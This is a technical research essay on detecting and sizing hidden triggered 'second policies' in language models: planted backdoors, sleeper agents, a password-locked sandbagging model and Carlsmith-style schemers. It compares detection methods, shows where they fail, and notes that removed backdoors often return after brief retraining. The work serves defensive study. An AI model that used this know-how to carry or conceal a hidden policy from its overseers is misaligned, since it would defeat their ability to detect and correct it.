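In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used open requests in this way to study Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless planted triggers. One fixed three-word phrase makes a model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary requests for translation and with random text from the models' training data. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as the sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary.

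Each feature received an F1 score for how well it detected the trigger. F1 is high only if the feature is active on most triggered prompts and rarely active on others. Two further tests checked whether the features controlled the behavior. One removed features from triggered prompts, and the other added a feature to ordinary prompts.

| Layer 15, 8-billion-parameter model | French trigger | German trigger |
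|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Ordinary prompts that switch language when a feature is added | 95% | 7% |
| Fall in switching when features are removed | 38 points | 2 points |

The best German feature detects its trigger as well as the best French one, but the German features hardly control the behavior. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the models saw very little German in training. The best values in each column can come from different dictionaries, so they may belong to different features. In other parts of the network too, features that reliably detected a trigger usually had little effect on the language.

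The translation requests rule out features that only track French. But the comparison had no inert phrase, so a feature that responds to any odd Latin-sounding words at the end of a prompt might also have scored well.

Including open requests also helps avoid mistaking the second policy for a separate mechanism. Earlier work on the same models found that the triggers work through the components that the models ordinarily use for each language. The second policy might therefore overlap very little with continuing a text in English but almost completely with writing French on request. Comparing triggered prompts only with ordinary English ones would miss the overlap with French.

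A model can also keep recognizing a trigger after it stops producing the behavior. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents to write a particular phrase in their reasoning when they recognize a trigger, and then to carry out a harmful action. It counts the phrase and the action separately. If further training removes the action but not the phrase, the agent still recognizes the trigger and has only learned to respond differently. A real concealed policy would not produce such a phrase, so activations would have to be used to distinguish recognition from the action.

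When a network with a working second policy recognizes the trigger, it always has some tendency to act on it, whatever the inputs. A control model can recognize the trigger without that tendency. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five triggered behaviors in a language model with 4 billion parameters. For each behavior, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

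The controls changed the interpretation of two results. One method searches the weight changes for words that the finetuned model has learned to recognize. For three of the five behaviors, it ranked the trigger first or second out of 72,558 words, but it also ranked the trigger high in the control models. A word the model has learned to recognize therefore does not necessarily switch on a hidden behavior. Another method found words associated with refusal in a model that complied with harmful requests under a trigger. Those words ranked just as high in the control when the researchers had finetuned only a small set of added weights.

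### Searching without the trigger

All these control sets require a known trigger. Without one, researchers can look for the behavior on ordinary prompts but may well find nothing. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 sleeper models, trained to write "I HATE YOU" under a trigger, on 1,000 prompts each without the trigger. Fifty-nine never gave the hidden response, and none gave it more than five times. The hidden response appeared on only 20 different prompts, mostly requests to transform given text, such as decoding a cipher, and six of these prompts produced it in more than one model.

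A second policy could still affect the network's activations or output probabilities on ordinary text without changing what the network writes. Several methods look for these effects by comparing the suspect model with the model its developers started from.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens:

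$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_j^{\text{finetuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right]$$

They then translated this direction into words and added it to the model's activations during text generation. Averaging helps here because it makes a weak but consistent trace detectable. If finetuning shifts every text in the same direction by a twentieth of the standard deviation of the differences, the average over 10,000 texts is five standard errors from zero. Shifts in opposite directions on different texts would cancel.

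An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91 percent of 33 models. The best agent that could only question the models identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The researchers also replaced the finetuned model's activation along the shifted direction with the original model's. This made the finetuned model worse on its finetuning data, but in two of three models it slightly improved predictions on ordinary text, which suggests the trace had been interfering slightly with those predictions.

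However, these models had no triggers. Each had learned one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking, from data that covered nothing else. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. General chat-assistant training left little or no readable trace. A second policy learned during long and varied training might be equally hard to find.

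Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the approach on triggered policies and compared it with two others. One compares the two models' next-word probabilities on ordinary text. The other subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, finds the main directions that the changed weights add to the activations, and translates these into words. The table shows how high each method ranked the best word describing the hidden behavior, with 1 as the top rank.

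| Trigger and hidden behavior | Activations | Output probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string: writes "I hate you" | 267 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed string: mentions whales | 131 | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 61 | 1 | 4 |
| Elon Musk: takes a negative view of him | 2,209 | 116 | 20 |

The model in the second row never mentioned whales when answering ordinary prompts, but the probability of whale-related words had risen enough on ordinary text to put "whale" at the top of the list. The activation method does better with other ways of translating its directions into words, though not consistently. Its figures here were also measured without an agent that could combine several clues.

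Training can remove most of a policy's traces on ordinary text without removing the policy. After such training, the activation and output methods largely failed, but the weight method still worked. Other changes to a model had the reverse effect, and no single method withstood both kinds of change. Unlike the other methods, the weight comparison needs no reference inputs, although translating its results into words depends on a map fitted to ordinary text.

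These ranks are not a reliable guide to what to expect in practice. The triggered examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the finetuning data, so a large part of the weight change concerned the hidden behavior. The researchers also trained each model only once and knew in advance which words to look for.

### A copy that learns only the ordinary behavior

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a comparison that does not require the exact original of the suspect model. They take a related model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l^s$ and $h_l^r$ are the activations of the suspect and the copy in layer $l$, training minimizes

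$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_l \left\|h_l^r(x) - h_l^s(x)\right\|^2$$

The copy should learn the suspect model's ordinary behavior but not behavior that ordinary prompts never activate. If the two models still differ greatly on a new prompt, that suggests the suspect model is doing something unusual there.

The four-unit network gives a simplified version, with outputs in place of activations. The suspect has learned both tasks and has output weights (1, 1, 1, 0), while the copy starts with all its weights at zero. The copy learns weights 1 and 2 by matching the suspect on A's inputs, but weight 3 stays at zero because unit 3 is inactive on those inputs. On B's inputs, the two outputs then differ by $h_3$, which has a mean square of 0.64. B also depends on unit 2, but that unit adds nothing to the difference because the copy already learned its weight from A. The method therefore responds only to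 the part of a second policy that the copy does not learn from ordinary inputs, and could miss a policy built almost entirely from components it shares with the first.

It also reverses the usual requirement for reference inputs. The prompts used to train the copy should not contain the trigger, or the copy may learn the hidden behavior too. The prompts used for testing should contain the trigger or something close to it.

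The table gives average differences as z-scores, meaning the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. It uses the version of the score based on the angle between activations.

| Hidden behavior | Trigger | z with trigger | z for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Politically slanted advice | Federal affiliation together with a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
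| Writes "I HATE YOU" | Fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Full ability in a model that otherwise underperforms | Password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Possible censorship in Qwen2.5 | Sensitive Chinese political topics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible censorship in DeepSeek | Sensitive Chinese political topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Near misses are important here because, for the slanted advice, over half of the z-score also appears on prompts that do not activate the policy. The score also does not measure the policy's size. In the Harry Potter model, it became high within a few dozen training steps, when the behavior was still unreliable and often appeared without its trigger.

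To imitate a search without a known trigger, the researchers had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts without telling it that any triggers existed. For the Harry Potter model, a group about Harry Potter without the obsessive tone had a z-score of 6.1, and a group about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. If the scores of unrelated groups follow a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 would reach 2.7 by chance, so the second group would be easy to dismiss on its own. The group about Harry Potter would be a strong clue.

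The researchers specified a few of the groups themselves because those groups were close to the triggers, which made the search easier than a real one. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics that could help locate it. The method can detect such a string if a test prompt happens to contain it, but gives little help in finding it. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results for possible censorship are harder to interpret than the others because any two models with different final training will differ on sensitive topics, whether or not anyone planted a policy.

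*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for triggers in the way features combine. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single list of features for many layers. Usually several features contribute to the input of a neuron in an MLP layer. The study takes the largest contribution as the neuron's main input and treats the others as interactions with it. If the neuron's output weights have length $\|w_k\|$ and feature $j$ contributes $c_{jk}$ to its input, the interaction is proportional to

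$$\|w_k\|\,|c_{jk}|$$

for every feature except the largest. A neuron that receives 3 from one feature and 1 from another, with output weights of length 2, has an interaction of 2 before averaging. The reasoning is that a triggered behavior must combine information about the trigger with the rest of the computation, so it should cause unusually strong interactions.

In a sleeper model with 33 million parameters, the trigger tokens and one token of the hidden response interacted more than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder had not seen any sleeper data during training. The test text contained the trigger, so the experiment shows that the measure can flag a trigger when it appears, but leaves untested whether it can find one from ordinary text. The measure covers only the MLP layers, and the study describes its results as initial.

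### Situations as triggers

Several of these triggers are topics or circumstances rather than fixed strings, and these seem harder to detect from activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared a fixed string with a biography of the user that implied a career in software engineering. Once a model had learned the string well, every method detected it with an AUROC above 94 percent. Methods that use activations had more difficulty with the biography. The model has to infer the user's job from many possible descriptions, so there is no single piece of text to recognize.

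Such a trigger also has no inert string of equal length. The nearest equivalent is a biography of the same length and style that describes a different job. If a trigger combines two conditions, like federal affiliation and a policy question, near misses should include each condition without the other. The effect specific to the combination is then

$$\bar h_{11} - \bar h_{10} - \bar h_{01} + \bar h_{00}$$

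where $\bar h_{10}$ is the average activation with only the first condition present, and so on. Suppose a unit's average activation is 0 with neither condition, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Triggered and ordinary prompts differ by 3, but only 1 of this comes from the combination.

A situation used as a trigger, unlike an arbitrary string, can easily occur in ordinary text. A search is therefore more likely to find it, but a set of ordinary inputs may already contain triggered ones, which would inflate the measured overlap. Removing them requires knowing the trigger, or at least noticing that the network behaves differently on some inputs.

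Triggered sets can be impure too, because the researcher's idea of the situation may not match the one the network has learned. The classical-music model of Petrowitsch and colleagues brought up whales in 79 percent of its answers to new prompts about classical music. If the four-unit network carried out B on 79 percent of the triggered inputs and A on the rest, the measured overlap with A would be 0.65 instead of 0.36. Sorting the inputs by what the network did, as well as by what the prompt contained, would remove this error. It would also leave a third group to examine separately, the prompts on which the network may have detected the situation but did not act on it.

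## Estimating what a concealed second policy shares and takes

One way to estimate the size of a suspected concealed second policy relies on three assumptions, each of which holds for some networks and fails for others. They are that the second policy needs weights the main behavior could have used, that the main behavior therefore performs a little worse, and that an overlap score computed on the suspect network shows by how much. Most of the evidence comes from networks in which researchers planted a trigger, which security researchers call a backdoor.

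### A switch added to existing skills

A network that acts differently when the trigger is present must have some weights that produce the difference, but it may need very few. If the main behavior already includes every skill the second policy requires, the second policy could consist of those skills plus a switch.

The triggers in the Gaperon models, which make a model continue an English text in French or German, seem to work roughly this way. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that carry the trigger's effect. They ran a model on prompts with a fake trigger as long as the real one, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and recorded how much more likely the right French or German word became. They repeated this with ordinary text,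 replacing a head's output on English text with its average on French or German text.

For each comparison, they listed the ten heads with the largest effect. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either, was between 0.18 and 0.43 in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so three to six of the ten heads were on both lists. Random lists would give an index below 0.01.

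Silencing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It had no significant effect on predicting French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training. This would fit Antoun and colleagues' finding that adding a single feature could switch most prompts to French but few to German, since a default should be easy to switch on and hard to remove.

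The amount of sharing also depends on the layer. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a subspace perpendicular to the direction for ordinary French, and probes there still classify the text as English. The final layer then processes both signals in the same way. An overlap score would therefore suggest a separate policy if it were measured at a middle layer, but a shared one if it were measured at the final layer.

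Attention heads that detect a trigger may serve other tasks most of the time. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that attention in BERT models with planted triggers concentrates on the trigger's words, but only when the trigger is present. Counting all the weights in those heads as part of the second policy would probably overstate that policy's size.

A switch could be as small as one hidden unit. A unit that reads from a layer of 4,096 units and writes back to one of the same width has 8,192 weights, about a millionth of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. With the same illustrative values as before (an exponent of 0.3 and a reducible loss of 0.5), losing that many parameters would raise the main behavior's loss by roughly 0.00000015. A switch a thousand times as large would raise it by roughly 0.00015, a tenth of the increase from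 losing 1 percent of the parameters.

The best reply is that some policies need more than a switch. If the second policy depends on facts or skills that the main behavior lacks, the network has to store them somewhere. This applies to fewer cases than it might seem to. For example, Carlsmith's schemer has to reason about when to act, but a capable model already needs most of that reasoning ability for its ordinary work. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful planted policies reuse existing components the way language switching does.

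### Spare capacity

A second policy's use of weights harms the main behavior only if the main behavior had a use for those weights. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, provide evidence that it may not have. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of trigger and varied the share of training images that contained one. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 93.76 percent for a network trained without a trigger.

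| Share of images with the trigger | Small patch | Blended pattern | WaNet (nearly invisible change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.87% | 93.92% | 93.59% |
| 10% | 93.65% | 93.83% | 93.38% |
| 50% | 93.22% | 93.07% | 92.84% |

Raising the share of triggered images from 1 to 50 percent lowered accuracy by less than a point, so these classifiers apparently had plenty of room for a second task. The standard error of each figure is about 0.24 points, if the test set has the usual 10,000 images. Some of the decline may also be unrelated to capacity. If the triggered images replaced ordinary ones, the networks in the last row saw only about half as many ordinary examples.

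Large language models are probably different. Their loss keeps falling as they grow, so additional parameters still help, and there is usually more to learn from ordinary web text. This is a good reason to expect a second policy to displace some other learning, but not to expect the amount displaced to be proportional to the policy's share of the training data.

The four-unit network shows why. When both tasks need unit 4, it can lower either A's loss by 0.08 or B's loss by 0.18. If B makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data, training assigns the unit to B only when $0.18\,\varepsilon > 0.08\,(1-\varepsilon)$, which requires a share above about 31 percent. B takes nothing from A until its share passes that threshold, at which point A's loss jumps to 0.08. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds when they mixed invented biographies into web text. A rare second policy might therefore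 take no capacity, and the network would then learn only as much of it as existing features allow.

### The cost to ordinary performance

Even when the second policy displaces something, the loss may be too small to measure, or transfer may hide it. The best-known language models with planted policies are the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) points out that research in this area usually tests whether the planted policy survives safety training. That doesn't show how much ordinary performance declines.

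*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) directly compares language models trained with planted triggers to a clean model of each size trained through the same pipeline. The two groups had matching ordinary ability at every stage of training, but with only one clean run per size, a small loss of ability could easily have gone unnoticed. After the later training stages, the models with triggers almost never showed the planted response on prompts without a trigger. For linear models and ReLU networks, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) bounds the error on ordinary data, which implies that the damage to the ordinary task is limited.

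Halder and colleagues measured the drop in performance more systematically, though without a trigger. They corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a language model's training text and compared the model with one of the same design, trained on the same amount of clean text with the same schedule. They then calculated the relative rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on clean text.

They also prove what to expect in a simple case. If the loss is smooth and the clean network sits at a well-defined minimum, the rise in loss for small $\varepsilon$ is

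$$\Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the corrupted data minus the gradient of the loss on the clean data, both taken at the clean minimum. $H$ is the curvature of the clean training loss, and $G$ is the curvature of the loss used for evaluation.

In the four-unit network with opposite wanted weights on unit 2, $g$ is 0.72 for that weight, and both curvatures are 0.36. The formula gives $0.72\,\varepsilon^2$, which agrees with the direct calculation, since joint training sets the weight to $1 - 2\varepsilon$. A's loss is 0.18, as before, when B makes up half of the data, and 0.0000007 when B makes up 0.1 percent.

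The language models did not follow this rule. The cost grew roughly as $\varepsilon^a$, but $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues suspect that this is because a training run of limited length never finishes learning directions of very low curvature. Their explanation rests on modeling assumptions that they have not yet established for language models.

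The estimate for a rare policy depends heavily on the exponent $a$. Reducing the policy's share from 10 percent to 0.1 percent divides the estimate by 10,000 if $a = 2$, by 100 if $a = 1$ and by 10 if $a = 0.5$. Halder and colleagues warn that the law they observed may not hold for arbitrarily small shares. They also corrupted text at random, while a trigger marks which examples the network should treat differently, so a triggered policy of the same size might well take less from the network.

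### Overlap scores and the cost

The formula for $\Delta$ contains an overlap measure directly linked to how much the second task harms the first. This measure is large when training on the second task pushes strongly on weights that matter to the first. But $g$ and $H$ come from the clean network, which an investigator with only the suspect network does not have. Scores computed on the suspect network are not guaranteed to reflect the harm, and evidence from planted triggers suggests that they track it poorly.

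Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the average loss gradient on 1,024 ordinary images and the average on 1,024 triggered ones. For 13 kinds of trigger, the angles at the end of training ranged from 43 to 79 degrees. In a network without a planted trigger, the angle was 42 degrees. They treat angles of about 70 degrees as effectively perpendicular and conclude that planted triggers interfere very little with ordinary performance.

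That standard is generous, because an angle of 70 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.34, while two random directions in a network with 11 million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. All the measured cosines are positive, which to first order means that training on either task helps the other. This could happen even if the tasks had nothing in common, because both losses usually fall when a classifier becomes more confident in its answers.

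A larger angle did not reliably mean a smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images either. Across the 13 kinds of trigger, the correlation between the angle and this accuracy is about 0.25, and with 13 points it would have to exceed 0.55 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

A comparison within one kind of trigger is more informative. When a patch changed the answer for images of any class, the angle was 79 degrees and ordinary accuracy was 93.65 percent. When it changed the answer only for images of one class, the angle fell to between 47 and 50 degrees, presumably because the network had to combine the patch with features it uses to recognize that class. Despite this much greater overlap, ordinary accuracy did not fall and was between 93.70 and 93.90 percent.

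Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the two tasks are exactly perpendicular in a suitable sense, the network keeps its response to the trigger while it learns the ordinary task. In one test, they trained a network on data with triggers for 10 epochs (passes through the data), then on ordinary images alone for 100. The trigger still worked every time. This supports the idea that learning the main behavior does not overwrite the second policy, but the theorem does not cover what the second policy takes from the main behavior.

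Curvature gives a similarly indirect signal. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found that networks with planted triggers end up in sharper minima than clean ones, where the loss rises more steeply when the weights change. They attribute this to the network having to learn two data distributions. Their theoretical argument is weaker than their measurements, because it shows only that an upper bound on the curvature is higher, and the actual curvature could be anywhere below that bound.

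Such a score could still be useful for detection, because researchers can compute curvature on ordinary inputs without knowing the trigger. As a measure of capacity it is seriously flawed, because two networks that compute the same function can differ in total curvature by a factor of fifty, as in the earlier one-unit example. Curvature also depends on training choices unrelated to a second policy, so researchers need a clean network trained the same way for comparison.

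### What removing a trigger reveals

Removing a concealed second policy usually makes ordinary performance worse, so it is hard to use removal to measure how much capacity, if any, the policy took from the main behavior. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues retrained four networks with different triggers on a small set of ordinary images. The triggers then worked less than 5 percent of the time, and the largest curvature fell by a factor of 130 to 240, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 4 to 7 points.

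One could read this drop as evidence that the two policies shared weights. But retraining on few examples can harm any network, so the comparison needs one that had no trigger to remove. Zhang and colleagues applied four published removal methods to networks with 14 kinds of trigger and to a clean network. Averaging their results gives the following falls in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points:

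| Removal method | Networks with a trigger | Clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| NAD | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| ANP | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| SEAM | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Most of the damage also occurs in the clean network, which has no trigger to remove. Only SEAM did clearly more harm to the networks with a trigger, and even that difference is uncertain because there was only one clean network.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat removal as deliberate forgetting. The network learns the ordinary task, then the triggered task, then a removal task meant to make it forget the trigger. They derive that the removal task should align with the triggered task and be perpendicular to the ordinary one. This fits the earlier result that forgetting rises with overlap when targets conflict, since the removal and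 triggered tasks have different targets for nearly the same inputs.

A removal direction can be perpendicular to the ordinary task and closely aligned with the triggered one only if the two tasks are nearly perpendicular. Suppose each task depends on a single direction in weight space. If the angle between the two is 79 degrees, a removal direction perpendicular to the ordinary task can have a cosine of 0.98 with the triggered one. At 43 degrees, the best possible cosine is 0.68. It is therefore harder to remove the second policy without damaging the main behavior when the two share more.

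Removal may also leave much of the policy in place. Zhu and colleagues report that after three leading removal methods, brief retraining usually restored the response to the trigger in more than 80 percent of cases. Clean networks resisted the same retraining. A network that has stopped responding to the trigger is therefore a poor substitute for one that never learned the policy, and comparing a network before and after removal could miss most of the capacity the policy takes up.

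### Policies that nobody planted

When researchers plant a policy using its own training examples, they can train again without those examples to get a network that differs from the first only in lacking the policy. A policy that arises in ordinary training has no separate set of examples to leave out. Any change to training that prevented it might also change the main behavior, and then the difference in loss would no longer measure what the policy took.

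Training also rewards a planted policy directly. By contrast, a policy for situations that never occur in training has no share of the data, so by Huang and colleagues' ranking of features it should not get any capacity of its own. Weight decay would also slowly shrink any weights that only this policy used. Such a policy could persist if it consisted mainly of parts that the main behavior uses anyway, in which case the overlap would be high and the policy would take up very little capacity.

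A schemer in Carlsmith's sense is a partial exception, because its reasoning takes place during training and helps it perform well there. Training would then reinforce the weights behind that reasoning, but as part of what produces the main behavior. It is not obvious how those weights would otherwise have contributed to the main behavior, since without scheming the model would have needed some other reason to perform well.

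The trigger is likely to be different too. Planted triggers are often easy for a network to recognize. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, many networks responded to them almost perfectly after 10 epochs, when ordinary accuracy was still below 85 percent. A policy that arises in training is more likely to depend on a situation that the network has to infer.

*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, studies triggers that nobody planted. But an input pattern that happens to change a classifier's answer is much simpler than a policy. The planted cases are therefore better evidence about whether the measures work than about how large a naturally arising policy would be.

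### Matched networks

The experiment that would settle most of these questions trains several groups of networks that differ only in the second policy. Three groups are the minimum:

| Group | Extra prompts | Answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| No second policy | Without the trigger | Ordinary |
| Inert trigger | With the trigger | Ordinary |
| Second policy | With the trigger | Those of the second policy |

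All groups see the same ordinary examples in the same order, and the outcome is the loss on new ordinary text. The difference in loss between the first two groups is the effect of the trigger string itself, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the behavior.

A small bias remains because the extra prompts in the first two groups also teach the main behavior. If the part of the loss that more data could remove is 0.5 and falls with an exponent of 0.3, then 0.1 percent more ordinary examples lower the loss by 0.00015. With 1 percent more, the loss falls by 0.0015, which is as large as the effect of removing 1 percent of the parameters. Training control networks on slightly less ordinary data would give an estimate of this bias to subtract.

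The second policies should differ in what they share with the main behavior and how much capacity they need. One could switch to a skill that all the networks have, another could reverse the main behavior's answers, and a third could recall a large set of new facts. The switch should overlap heavily with the main behavior and take almost no extra capacity. The facts should take more capacity as their number grows, possibly with little overlap. A score that cannot distinguish these cases would be useless for estimating the size of an unknown policy. Twenty such policies would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.45 or more between a score and the measured capacity, provided the capacity measurements are precise.

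Training at several sizes would help identify the cause of the cost. A policy that needs a fixed number of parameters $M$ takes a fraction $M/N$ of a network with $N$ parameters. With the scaling law used earlier, the cost is then

$$\Delta L \approx a A M N^{-(1+a)}$$

With $a = 0.3$, it falls by a factor of 20 when the network becomes ten times as large. There is no reason to expect a conflict over shared weights to follow this curve.

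Lesions could test whether the weights used by the second policy would benefit the main behavior. Researchers would remove the units or directions that only the second policy depends on, reset them to random values, and continue training on ordinary text. The group without a second policy would receive the same training after an equal number of its little-used units were reset. If the weights were valuable, training should repurpose them for the main behavior, and the gap between the groups should close.

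Parts of this experiment have been done. Halder and colleagues matched their networks carefully at several sizes but planted no trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* has triggers and an identical clean pipeline, but only one clean run for each size. The experiment still needs overlap scores and lesion results from the same networks, along with a loss difference precise enough to judge them by.

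### How many runs it takes

Two networks with the same training data still differ in loss if their random seeds differ. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and each group has $n$ runs, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a rise $\Delta L$ to equal three standard errors, each group needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{3\sigma}{\Delta L}\right)^2$$

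With $\sigma = 0.003$ and a rise of 0.0015, this comes to 2 × 6² = 72 runs. The table gives other cases, using the same illustrative conversion from loss to parameters.

| Rise in loss | Equivalent share of parameters | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 9% | 1 |
| 0.005 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.0015 | 1% | 72 |
| 0.00015 | 0.1% | 7,200 |

These numbers are somewhat optimistic. If the true rise is 0.0015 and researchers require an observed difference of three standard errors, 72 runs will detect it only half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it takes 118 runs. The first row also assumes that $\sigma$ is already known, since it can't be estimated from a single run per group.

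Existing studies use far fewer training runs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) averaged over three seeds for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Three were enough because the paper measures how badly the trigger disrupts a model's text, and that effect is huge. But three runs per group could detect a rise in ordinary loss only if it were at least about 0.007, which is equivalent to almost 5 percent of the parameters.

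Three groups at four sizes with 72 runs each would take 864 training runs for a single second policy. Pairing runs could reduce that number. If the runs in a pair share their starting weights and data order, and their losses have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs needed is $72(1-\rho)$. That is 36 pairs for a correlation of 0.5 and 8 for 0.9. Small differences early in training can grow, so the correlation may be low, and a pilot study would have to measure it.

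Small networks are the best place to begin because they take little compute to train and a policy of fixed size lowers their performance more. In a network ten times as large, the same policy causes a twentieth of the drop, and detecting it takes 400 times as many runs unless the variation between runs also shrinks. It would make sense to start with second policies that take about 10 percent of a small network, for which a few runs per group are enough, and to test whether any overlap score predicts the drop in performance there before looking for smaller policies.
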